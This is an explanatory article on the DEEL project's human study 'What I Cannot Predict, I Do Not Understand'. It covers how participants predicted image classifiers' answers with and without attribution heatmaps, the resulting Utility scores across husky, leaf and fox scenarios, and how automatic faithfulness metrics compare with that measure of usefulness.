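# The DEEL project's human test of explanation methods: "What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand"

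## What the study asked, and how to run its experiment

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, such as "husky" or "wolf". Current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular photograph was labelled "wolf". Explainability researchers write other programs to explain these labels. The most common kind, the attribution method, scores how much each part of the input mattered to the output. For a picture, the scores form a heatmap, with the important regions in the hottest colours.

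In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested whether such heatmaps help the people who look at them. Online workers studied a classifier's answers, some with heatmaps and some without, and then guessed what the same classifier would answer on new pictures. If heatmaps carry useful information, the people who had them should guess better. They did so in two of the three scenarios.

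### Where the study came from

The authors did the work within DEEL (DEpendable and Explainable Learning), a research project with teams in Toulouse and Quebec. DEEL launched in 2018 to develop machine learning that manufacturers could get certified for critical systems, mainly in aerospace and transport. IRT Saint Exupéry, a Toulouse research institute that helps manage DEEL, counts 27 partners in the first phase, 15 of them from industry, and puts the budget for 2018 to 2023 at €30 million. The Quebec partners include Bell, CAE, Thales and Bombardier, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *AI and critical systems in aerospace, transport and mobility* (2022).

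The experiment uses pictures of huskies and wolves, leaves from two plant families, and two species of fox, rather than images from that industry. A reader who wants to apply the findings to a runway detector has to argue separately that they transfer.

Thomas Serre, the senior author, is a professor at Brown University and also belongs to ANITI, the Toulouse artificial intelligence institute that supports DEEL in France. Julien Colin and Rémi Cadène worked with Serre at Brown. Thomas Fel was Serre's doctoral student in Toulouse and was also based at SNCF, the French railway company. The four posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv in December 2021, and the paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2022. Citations with either year refer to the same work. The four were not hostile to heatmaps. In his published thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*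 (2025), Fel places the study right after three papers on building heatmaps or using them to grade models, and he calls the outcome surprising.

### Why prediction stands in for understanding

One simple way to make a heatmap is to cover a small patch of the picture, run the classifier again, note how far its score for "wolf" falls, and repeat with other patches. The patches that lower the score most when covered get the hottest colours. Other methods use the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as a pixel changes. Both approaches show where the important pixels are, but not what about them mattered. If the hot region is a fox's ear, the viewer still has to work out whether the ear's size, shape or colour made the difference.

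A heatmap can look convincing and teach the viewer nothing, so researchers need a way to test whether an explanation helps people understand the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed several tests with people. In one, forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. This tests simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

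Colin and colleagues build their whole framework on the idea that someone who understands a classifier can predict its answers. They call participants meta-predictors because they predict a predictor. A participant who has grasped the classifier's rule can apply it to a new picture, and will expect the classifier's mistakes as well as its successes. For example, if a classifier answers "wolf" whenever there is snow, a participant who has worked this out will predict "wolf" for a husky on a ski slope, while one who hasn't will predict "husky".

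The test is also practical to run, because the experimenter can mark the answers without knowing the classifier's real rule. The answer key is just the list of the classifier's outputs.

Hase and Bansal give a reason to distrust people's own judgments of whether an explanation helped, though asking for them would be easier than running the experiment. They had users rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, then compared the ratings with the users' success at predicting the model. On film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. They found no sign that the ratings tracked success, though the interval is too wide to rule out a modest link.

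### Two earlier tests with people

The husky scenario goes back to *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which describes a deliberately bad classifier trained on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" for any picture with snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight right and two wrong, and asked whether they would trust it in the real world and how they thought it worked. They then asked again after showing the same ten pictures with explanations. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

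Those shifts are large, but a student can stop trusting a classifier without knowing what it will do next. The number of students who mentioned snow is closer to a measure of understanding. However, the experimenters could mark those replies only because they had rigged the classifier to rely on snow, and they would not have known the right answer for a classifier that nobody had rigged. Every student also looked at the ten pictures twice. The second look might have helped some of them notice the snow without the explanations, and no comparison group looked twice without explanations.

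Hase and Bansal came much closer to the later design. They tested 32 undergraduates on film reviews and records of people's incomes, using five explanation methods. In their forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new cases. The student then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test cases, and they balanced the cases so that naming the true label would not help. Colin and colleagues adopted both precautions.

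"What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand" changed the order used in Hase and Bansal's test, where everyone did the round without explanations first. By the second round, a student had studied the examples twice and had already seen every test case, so any benefit of practice would look like a benefit of the explanations. Hase and Bansal write that their design leaves explanations as the only possible source of improvement, but that is true only if practice has no effect. This objection most weakens their clearest positive result, a gain of 11.25 points on the income records with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single input. It weakens their many null results less, since practice should have raised those scores too, unless the students were getting tired. An advantage of their design is that each student serves as their own comparison, so the test needs fewer people.

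### The protocol, in order

Colin and colleagues keep each participant in one condition from start to finish, so nobody carries practice or a hint from a heatmap from one condition into another. Each scenario has eight conditions, including six that each use a different attribution method and a baseline in which participants see only the pictures and the classifier's answers.

The eighth condition, the control, is a placebo. Its participants see a heatmap computed from the picture alone, without the classifier, using filters that respond to edges and textures. This control is needed because a coloured overlay might make people look harder at a picture regardless of what it marks. If a real heatmap and the placebo both beat the baseline, the overlay itself may be responsible. The placebo can also make participants do worse by drawing attention to places that had nothing to do with the classifier's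 answer, which shows that they were using the heatmap.

Participants go through screening before the main task. They first complete a practice round, a simplified version of the experiment with pictures of cats, which checks that they can read a heatmap and infer a rule from it. They then take a short quiz on the instructions, which includes a question about whether the AI always makes the correct prediction (it doesn't). Colin and colleagues excluded anyone who got a practice image or a quiz question wrong on the first try.

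The main task has three sessions. In each session, the participant studies five training images, each shown with the classifier's answer and, except in the baseline condition, a heatmap. The participant then predicts the classifier's answer on seven new images. This gives a score after 5, 10 and 15 training images, which shows how quickly each method teaches.

Participants see no heatmap while making the seven predictions, so they can rely only on whatever rule they took from the training images. Colin and colleagues justify this by imagining an attribution method that only encodes the classifier's answer. Participants who could see its heatmaps would predict perfectly without knowing anything about how the classifier works. The worry is realistic. Hase and Bansal point out that a LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, which nearly reveals the output, and they list three earlier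 studies that used the same items for explaining and for testing.

Participants never see the true labels either, though Hase and Bansal showed them in the learning phase. Colin and colleagues leave them out because the task is to predict the classifier, and participants who saw the true labels could easily end up learning about foxes instead.

The choice of pictures matters more than any of this. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a participant who ignores it and names the animal will "predict" its answers with 95% accuracy. Colin and colleagues therefore picked images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which lowers that participant's accuracy to 50%. In the fox scenario, they also told participants that the AI had answered "red fox" half the time and "kit fox" the other half, so pressing the same button every time also gives 50% accuracy. This design is hard to meet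 because it needs two classes that the classifier confuses often enough to produce the errors, which is why they chose the two foxes.

The leaves scenario is an exception, because Colin and colleagues did not explicitly control for prior knowledge there. They assumed that lay participants cannot tell Betulaceae (the birch family) from Celastraceae (the spindle family). That assumption is reasonable for online workers but would not hold for botanists, so anyone repeating the scenario with experts would need to restore the balancing.

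While predicting, participants can look back at the five training images from the current session, which stay on the screen or a short scroll away. Hase and Bansal had not allowed this, and some of their students reported trouble remembering what they had learned. Without the images, the experimenter could not tell whether a low score came from a bad explanation or a bad memory. Images from earlier sessions are not shown, to keep the screen from filling up, so participants still have to remember what they learned from those.

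Each of the three sessions also includes an extra test image to check attention. This catch trial is a copy of a training image whose answer is still on display, so a participant who misses it is probably clicking at random. Colin and colleagues left out of their analysis anyone who missed any of the three.

### Participants and cost

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They favoured workers who held the platform's Master qualification, or who had completed 10,000 tasks and had an acceptance rate above 98%. The experiment took about five to eight minutes and paid $1.40.

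After screening, 723 participants remained, or about 30 per condition: 242 in the husky scenario, 240 in the leaves scenario and 241 in the fox scenario. Screening excluded 37% of the recruits, even though they came from a preselected pool. At that rate, getting 30 usable participants takes nearly 50 recruits. The practice round and the quiz come before the split into conditions, so those exclusions cannot bias the comparison. The catch trials come after the split, so a careful report would give the number of catch-trial failures in each condition, in case one kind of heatmap led more people to click carelessly.

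Testing one method in one scenario costs about $50, which covers only the explanation group. A new classifier also requires a baseline group and a placebo group, so testing the first method costs roughly $150. Each further method on the same pictures costs another $50.

Colin and colleagues released a Python package called Metapredictor, but it is only about five kilobytes, and its page still lists the tutorial for testing one's own method as "coming soon". Someone running the test should expect to build the interface from the paper's description.

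### The Utility score

The score compares two groups of people. Let K be the number of training images participants have seen so far. Then

Utility-K = (accuracy of the explanation group after K images) ÷ (accuracy of the baseline group after K images)

where accuracy means the share of test images on which the participant's prediction matches the classifier's answer. A value of 1 means the explanations brought no benefit. Below 1, the people with explanations did worse than the people without.

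Here is the calculation for Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer of the network, in the husky scenario:

| Session | K | With Grad-CAM | Baseline | Utility-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 10 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 15 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |

A single Utility score then summarizes the three sessions. Colin and colleagues define it as the area under the Utility-K curve, but their published figures match the mean of the three ratios. For Grad-CAM, that mean is 1.34, while the area computed with the trapezoid rule and divided by the width of the interval is 1.33. The difference is tiny, but the mean is the better choice for comparing a new method with the published ones.

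A Utility of 1.34 here means a gain of about 21 percentage points, or one and a half more correct predictions in every seven.

Because Utility is a ratio, its maximum depends on the baseline group's accuracy. In the husky scenario, the baseline group averaged 61.6%, so an explanation group with perfect accuracy would score 1.62. If the baseline group had averaged 80%, the maximum would be only 1.25. Utility scores from different scenarios are therefore not on the same scale, and the raw accuracies are worth reporting beside them.

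Groups of 30 are also small. At 21 predictions per person, each condition has 630 answers. Even if all those answers were independent, two groups with identical understanding and accuracy near 60% could by chance produce a Utility anywhere from about 0.91 to 1.09. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the true range is wider, and a Utility of 1.05 is not evidence that an explanation helped. Colin and colleagues ran an analysis of variance across all eight conditions, then compared pairs with Tukey's test, which allows for the number of comparisons.

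### Limits of the test

Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only novices and that having to pay participants is a drawback of the method. The first limitation is more serious for a project like DEEL. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish tests in which experts do their real job from tests in which lay people do a simplified one, and this study is the second kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suspect that a user's expertise and available time both affect what sort of explanation the user needs. An engineer preparing a vision system for certification may have weeks and a lot of background knowledge, while the participants had eight minutes and 15 pictures. A heatmap that starts to help only after a hundred examples would score 1 in this experiment.

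The task is also narrow, with only two possible answers each time. Many classifiers choose among hundreds of classes, and someone trying to foresee an error in practice isn't told which two labels are possible. Because the pictures are balanced so that the classifier gets half of them wrong, the score measures how well people predict it at an error rate it would seldom have in use.

The whole experiment also rests on equating understanding with prediction, but a participant can have one without the other. A participant might notice that the classifier labels bright pictures "wolf" and predict well throughout the test without realising that the cue is snow. A husky on pale sand could then mislead them. Another might correctly gather that the classifier relies on the fine veins of a leaf but still predict badly because the veins are hard to see. People also want explanations for purposes other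 than prediction. In a separate experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers with no training in machine learning read explanations of a text classifier and marked the words it should ignore, without being asked to predict its outputs. After retraining without those words, the classifier did better on web pages from outside its training data.

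## Reading the results from the three scenarios

Colin and colleagues compared six attribution methods. Some produce finer heatmaps than others, which may explain why the best method for huskies was not the best for leaves.

### How the six methods make a heatmap

- Saliency computes the gradient of the class score at every pixel and colours the pixel by the gradient's size. At a hot pixel, a tiny change would move the score a lot.
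- Gradient times Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value, which tends to give a sharper map.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a blank picture and turns it into the real one in small steps, adding up the gradients on the way. It then multiplies the total by the difference between the real pixel and the blank one.
- SmoothGrad makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients. Colin and colleagues used 80 copies.
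- Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids, each recording where some pattern occurs in the picture. It weights each grid by its influence on the class score, adds them up, discards negative values and stretches the result to the size of the picture.
- Occlusion covers one patch after another and records each fall in the score, here with patches a tenth of the picture's size.

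The first four methods give every pixel its own value, so their maps can pick out a thin line, while Grad-CAM and Occlusion produce broad blobs.

### The scores

The table gives the Utility scores that Colin and colleagues published. An asterisk marks a method whose participants did significantly better than the baseline group in Tukey's test. The last row shows the baseline group's accuracy, averaged over the three sessions.

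| Condition | Husky | Leaves | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Placebo (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Baseline accuracy | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |

Recomputed scores may differ slightly from these in the second decimal place. *CRAFT* (2022), a later DEEL paper that reprints the table, describes Utility as accuracy averaged over the three sessions and then divided by the baseline accuracy. For Integrated Gradients on huskies, that gives the published 1.15, while averaging the three session ratios gives 1.16.

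The three scenarios are not a random sample of uses, so the table doesn't show that heatmaps help in two out of three cases generally. Colin and colleagues included the huskies to check their procedure, because Ribeiro and colleagues had already reported that explanations exposed the snow bias. They included ImageNet, the large photo collection that supplied the foxes, partly because earlier work had found heatmaps unhelpful there. So they had reason to expect heatmaps to help with the huskies and fail with the foxes.

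### Huskies

The husky classifier used InceptionV1, the same network as in the original study, with a similar set of biased pictures. It relied on the background, snow or grass, rather than on the animal.

An analysis of variance compares the differences between conditions with the differences among people in the same condition. If the conditions made no difference, the F statistic would be close to 1. Here, F(7, 234) was 9.19 (p < 0.001). Three methods beat the baseline in the pairwise tests: Grad-CAM (p < 0.001), Occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034).

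Colin and colleagues also report an effect size of η² = 0.089, meaning that the condition accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores. This figure could mislead someone planning the size of a new study, because an F of 9.19 with those degrees of freedom corresponds to about 22% of the variation between participants. The published figure is probably lower because it also includes variation between each participant's three sessions.

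The overall score does not show how quickly people learned. Participants with Saliency maps began slightly below the baseline group, at 53.9% against 55.7%. After 15 training images they reached 73.3%, about ten points above the baseline group and level with the Integrated Gradients group. The Grad-CAM group had already reached 77.6% after five images. These results suggest that people learned slowly from Saliency maps, and that the maps' Utility of 1.06 mostly reflects low early scores.

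### Leaves

The leaves scenario tests whether a heatmap can teach people a strategy they do not already know. Colin and colleagues chose Betulaceae and Celastraceae because leaf shape does not distinguish the two families. If it did, participants might have noticed the difference and predicted well without the heatmaps. Instead, they should have needed the finer cues that the heatmaps marked, such as the veins and the leaf margin. Palaeobotanists, who identify fossil plants, face the same kind of problem.

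The effect was statistically significant but smaller than in the husky scenario (F(7, 232) = 4.29, p < 0.001, η² = 0.042). Saliency (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and Integrated Gradients (p = 0.03) beat the baseline.

However, the task was easier for unaided people than intended. The baseline group predicted 70.1% of the classifier's answers after five images and 78.6% after fifteen, the best baseline performance in any scenario, so these participants evidently found some usable cue without a heatmap. As they improved, the heatmaps' advantage shrank. Between the fifth and fifteenth images, the lead fell from 13 points to 4 for Saliency users and from 13 to 8 for SmoothGrad users. In this scenario the heatmaps mainly helped people learn faster, and the experiment is too short to show whether any advantage would last.

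### Why the ranking changed

Saliency tied for last among the six methods on huskies and tied for first on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that different methods suit cues of different sizes.

The gradient can change abruptly from one pixel to the next, so when a classifier relies on a large area such as a snowy background, a Saliency map may break that area into scattered dots. A viewer cannot easily tell whether the dots represent one large cue or a complicated combination of small ones. SmoothGrad averages away much of this noise, and it helped in the husky scenario. Grad-CAM and Occlusion highlight broad regions, which suits a background.

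Veins and leaf margins are thin, so a fragmented map does less harm. Saliency worked well on the leaves, and SmoothGrad's averaging did not improve on it. The broad regions of Grad-CAM and Occlusion could cover a vein and much of the leaf around it, leaving the viewer unsure which part mattered.

This account fits most of the table, but Colin and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, and some of the scores fit it badly. Gradient times Input also produces fine maps, yet it had the lowest score of the six methods on leaves. They also write that people seemed to need more time to pick up the fine cues from coarse maps. Occlusion users did start slowly, at 78.8%, before rising to 86.1%, but Grad-CAM users scored 81.9% after five images, close to Saliency's 83.2%.

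The differences among methods on leaves are also small. Integrated Gradients passed the significance test and Grad-CAM did not, but their users averaged 83.4% and 82.6% accuracy, too small a gap to prefer one over the other. The evidence for the change in ranking comes mostly from the huskies, where Grad-CAM users were 17 points more accurate than Saliency users. To test the account fairly, researchers would need to choose a new classifier with a known cue, predict from the size of that cue which methods should help, and only then recruit participants.

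### Foxes

The third classifier was ResNet50, a widely used network already trained on ImageNet. The aim was to help people understand its errors on the two foxes.

No method scored above 1.00, and an analysis of variance showed no significant difference among the conditions (F(7, 233) = 1.26, p > 0.05). The baseline group also did poorly, with about 60% accuracy when guessing would give 50%. Colin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was useful here. They favor the explanation that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not which features it detected there.

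They could compare their results with an earlier study by Shen and Huang (2020), *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, which had 150 Mechanical Turk workers guess the mistakes of an ImageNet classifier. Each worker saw a picture and its correct label and learned that an algorithm had misidentified it. The worker then tried to pick the algorithm's wrong answer from five options, four of them drawn at random from ImageNet's thousand labels. Some workers also saw five heatmaps of the picture: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from a method that searches for a small part of the picture that is enough to preserve the model's output.

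In the first experiment, workers with heatmaps guessed correctly 73% of the time and workers without them 81%. That comparison was flawed because the two conditions used different pictures and 36 of the 45 workers took part in both. Shen and Huang then ran a stricter version that used the same 200 new pictures in both conditions and let no worker take part in both. Accuracy was 63% with heatmaps and 73% without, a significant difference.

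The breakdown by type of error helps interpret the fox results, because red foxes and kit foxes look alike. In the stricter experiment, the heatmaps lowered accuracy from 84% to 66% where the classifier had confused two similar-looking things. Without a heatmap, workers could choose the option that most resembled the object in the picture, and the heatmaps may have drawn them away from that good strategy.

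The drop was just as large, from 59% to 41%, where the classifier had probably relied on the background, even though heatmaps helped people notice the background in the husky scenario. This may be because participants in the husky scenario saw the same background rule at work in 15 pictures, while Shen and Huang's workers had to explain unrelated mistakes one at a time.

Heatmaps therefore did not help people anticipate ImageNet errors in either study, even though the tasks were quite different. Shen and Huang's workers could see the heatmaps while guessing, which should have made the task easier if the maps revealed the answer. Only Shen and Huang found clear harm, but they acknowledge that showing several kinds of heatmap together may have made each less effective.

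### What the fox result can rule out

A non-significant result from about 30 people per condition does not prove that the heatmaps had no effect. In the husky scenario, Integrated Gradients users were 9.5 percentage points more accurate than the baseline group, but the difference was not significant in Tukey's test. If people's accuracy varied as much in the fox scenario, the test could easily have missed a real benefit of five points.

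A large benefit on foxes is much less plausible. Grad-CAM users gained 21 points on huskies, but on foxes they finished 6 points below the baseline group. If the true gain on foxes were also 21 points, a loss of 6 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

The six fox scores also share one baseline group, so they are not six independent failures. If those 30 or so people happened to be good at the task, all six scores would be too low. The same problem affects the positive results in the other scenarios, where a weak baseline group would make every method look better. Someone repeating the test could reduce this risk without recruiting many more people by making only the baseline group two or three times as large as the others.

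Some of the fox groups improved with practice. Over the three sessions, SmoothGrad users went from 50.3% to 61.4% and Gradient times Input users from 50.0% to 62.6%. Both finished slightly above the baseline group's 58.8%. These gains are weak evidence of a real improvement, because the placebo group, whose maps contained no information about the classifier, moved by a similar amount in the opposite direction, from 60.7% to 48.5%.

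### Which method was most useful

Colin and colleagues name SmoothGrad as the most useful method they tested because it is the only one that significantly beat the baseline on both huskies and leaves. Fel repeats the claim in 2025.

Grad-CAM nevertheless has the higher average Utility, 1.22 against 1.17 over those two scenarios and 1.11 against 1.09 over all three. Averaging Utility across scenarios is rough because the baselines differ, but the order is the same in percentage points. The case for ranking SmoothGrad first depends on the leaves scenario, where its users beat Grad-CAM's by only 2.4 points.

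The choice of method should therefore depend on what the user is looking for. Grad-CAM has by far the stronger result for someone who suspects that a classifier relies on the background. SmoothGrad is a reasonable choice for someone who does not know what size of cue to expect. Colin and colleagues found no link between a method's usefulness and how long its users took, so time does not help in choosing between the methods.

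*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps for images, gives a broader reason not to rely on the ranking. The heatmaps sometimes improved people's performance, but often had no effect or even made it worse. The choice of heatmap method had surprisingly little influence on the outcome, while the task mattered more.

### What the placebo showed

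Colin and colleagues write that the placebo heatmaps made people worse at predicting the classifier, which they take to suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The table only partly supports this, because the placebo group scored below the baseline on huskies (0.95) and foxes (0.94) but slightly above it on leaves (1.02).

The two drops are small, about 3 points on huskies and 4 on foxes, and the authors report no significant difference between the placebo and the baseline. Nearly all of the fox drop comes from the last session. Three real methods, SmoothGrad, Occlusion and Grad-CAM, scored lower than the placebo on foxes, so the placebo's low score there cannot be explained by its map being unrelated to the classifier.

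The leaves result may have occurred because the placebo was partly informative by accident. The placebo marks edges and textures, which on a leaf often lie along the margin and the veins, the features the classifier seems to use. An experimenter can test for this before recruiting anyone by checking how much the placebo maps overlap with the real ones.

On huskies, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad users gained between 12 and 21 points, while the placebo brought no gain. The overlay alone therefore cannot explain the improvement, which must have come from information in the maps about the classifier.

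## Checking whether automatic scores or language models can replace participants

Running the test on every combination of twenty heatmap methods and ten classifiers would take about 10,000 recruits. Most developers instead use a proxy metric, an automatic score that replaces a test with people. Colin and colleagues checked whether such scores could have predicted which heatmaps helped their participants. DEEL researchers later kept the prediction task but replaced the participants with language models.

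### How Deletion, Insertion and μFidelity work

Most proxy metrics for heatmaps try to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually drives the model's output. The most common is Deletion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced together with Insertion. If a heatmap has marked the pixels the classifier relies on, removing those pixels should quickly lower the classifier's confidence. The calculation runs as follows:

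1. Run the classifier on a picture and note the class it chooses and the probability it gives that class.
2. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap.
3. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value, such as black, and run the classifier again.
4. Continue down the ranking, recording the probability of the original class each time.
5. Plot that probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

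With a faithful heatmap, the probability falls steeply and the area under the curve is small, so a lower Deletion score is better. Colin and colleagues report 1 minus Deletion, which makes higher scores better.

Insertion works in the other direction. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels in order of importance, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred copy rather than a plain background because pixels restored onto a plain background can form misleading shapes. For example, the classifier might label an oval patch as a balloon.

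μFidelity, which Colin and colleagues take from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, removes random sets of pixels. It then measures the correlation between the fall in the class score and the total importance that the heatmap gave to each set.

None of these scores involves human judgment, which Petsiuk and colleagues consider an advantage. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a correct heatmap marks the road, and a person who expected it to mark the car would wrongly count that as an error.

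However, the scores depend on technical choices. A picture with blacked-out pixels looks unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the probability. Colin and colleagues also note that a metric favours methods that use the same replacement value as it does. Their versions of Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both use zero, which is black in an ordinary picture. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) add in *Making Sense of Dependence* that Deletion favours sharp heatmaps and Insertion favours spread-out ones. In their benchmark, different methods led on the two scores.

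### Comparing the scores with Utility

Colin and colleagues compared faithfulness and Utility scores for six methods in three scenarios, which gave them 18 pairs of scores. They found no positive relation between Deletion-based faithfulness and Utility, and perhaps a weak negative one. Some of the methods that helped least on huskies and leaves were among the most faithful by this measure. Insertion and μFidelity did not predict Utility any better.

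Eighteen points can rule out only a strong relation. If 18 independent points showed a correlation of zero, the true correlation could still be anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.47. That range would exclude a metric good enough to replace participants, but not one with a modest positive relation to usefulness.

These points are not independent either. The same six methods appear three times, and all the points from one scenario share a classifier and a baseline group. A classifier that loses confidence quickly will give every method a good Deletion score, however good the method is. It is therefore fairer to compare methods within a scenario, but each scenario has only six points, so a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. No method helped on foxes, and the differences in Utility scores on leaves could be due to chance, so most of the usable evidence comes from six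 methods on one husky classifier.

Colin and colleagues made their abstract more cautious between versions. In the first, from December 2021, they wrote that the automatic measures "poorly reflect the practical usefulness of individual attribution methods". In the final abstract, they still raise the question of how well the metrics predict usefulness, but they report that usefulness varied widely between scenarios. They are bolder in the body of the final paper, where they suggest that too much focus on faithfulness comes at the expense of usefulness. The plot cannot support that, because they did not make a heatmap more faithful and then check whether people did worse with it.

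### An earlier comparison with human performance

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen had already compared automatic scores with people's performance in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021). Their 320 lay participants saw a picture, the classifier's label and its confidence, and in most conditions an explanation. They then decided whether the label was right.

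The three automatic scores in that study compare a heatmap with a box that a person drew around the object. The Pointing Game checks whether the hottest pixel lies inside the box. Intersection over union measures how much the hot region and the box overlap, and the third score counts an overlap of more than half as a success. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet pictures, the scores' correlations with human accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for a second heatmap method on both sets of pictures, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

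These correlations are each based on 150 pictures, so they are much more precise than the comparison based on 18 points. Even the highest, 0.22, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

The result does not carry over to Deletion, because scores based on boxes are valid only if the classifier relies on the object. A perfect heatmap of the husky classifier would mark the snow and fail the Pointing Game. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the correlations only on pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, where the right reply was always "yes". They therefore found only that well-placed heatmaps hardly made people more willing to accept a correct label, a narrower result than the paper's title suggests.

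### Why faithfulness still matters

Faithfulness would still matter even if the true correlation were zero. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the classifier works.

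That trick would not raise Utility, because participants see no heatmap while predicting. But an unfaithful heatmap could still raise it. Suppose a classifier relies on snow and the heatmap marks the grey sky above it. Participants would learn to answer "wolf" under grey skies and predict well as long as snow and grey skies occur together. An engineer who used the same heatmap to repair the classifier would try to correct a reliance on grey sky and miss the reliance on snow.

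Some uses therefore require faithfulness whether or not the explanation helps anyone predict. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and they warn that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point to US lenders, who must by law state the principal reasons for refusing credit. Those reasons must be the real ones, even if they would not help the applicant predict the lender's next decision.

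Colin and colleagues also treat faithfulness as important, but they describe a trade-off between completeness and understandability. A printout of all a network's parameters would be completely faithful but unusable, while a very simple explanation may be easy to follow but wrong. They expect the most useful explanation to lie in between. If they are right, usefulness rises with faithfulness and then falls, so a straight line fitted to usefulness against faithfulness could be almost flat even though faithfulness matters a great deal.

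A poor result for Deletion also doesn't show that every measure of faithfulness would do poorly. Shanklin and colleagues showed that any two of the three measures they examined can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three resemble Deletion and Insertion, since one removes the highlighted words from a text and the other keeps only those words. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a measure has to justify the choice by the explanation's purpose.

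An automatic score is more useful for screening out bad methods than for choosing the best one. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends checking faithfulness before recruiting participants, because a study with unfaithful explanations might measure only a placebo effect.

### Two other candidate predictors

Faithfulness did not explain why heatmaps failed on the foxes, so Colin and colleagues looked at how complicated the heatmaps were. Ideally, they would measure the length of the shortest program that produces each image, but nobody can compute that exactly. They approximated it with the size of the image after JPEG compression, which is much smaller for a smooth blob than for scattered dots.

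On huskies, simpler heatmaps were strongly associated with higher Utility. On leaves the result was inconclusive, and the fox heatmaps were not complex enough to explain why explanations failed on those images. File size, the measure of complexity, probably just separates the blobs of Grad-CAM and Occlusion from the finer maps, and the blobs did not have higher Utility on leaves.

The other candidate was how similar the marked regions look. Colin and colleagues cut out the regions that each method marked as most important and compared those from one class with those from the other. They used LPIPS, a measure that compares a neural network's internal responses to two image patches and matches human judgments of similarity well. They report 1 minus LPIPS, so a higher score means the regions look more alike.

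They used this score to test their explanation of the fox result, which was that heatmaps show "where" the features a classifier uses are in an image, but not "what" those features are. If they are right, heatmaps should help less when the marked regions look more alike.

| Similarity of marked regions | Husky | Leaves | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |
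| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.384 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |

Similarity varies with Utility much as the hypothesis predicts. The correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.75 over all 18 points. Within scenarios, it is −0.97 for huskies, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes, and only the husky correlation is statistically significant.

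Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may stop helping above a certain threshold of similarity, but a result in their own table contradicts this. To explain all six failures on foxes, the threshold could be no higher than 0.378, the lowest fox value. Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 on leaves, above every fox value, and its users significantly outperformed the baseline group. This one exception could be due to chance, but there is no other evidence for a threshold. The only other score above 0.378 outside the fox scenario is Gradient times Input on leaves, which did not help significantly.

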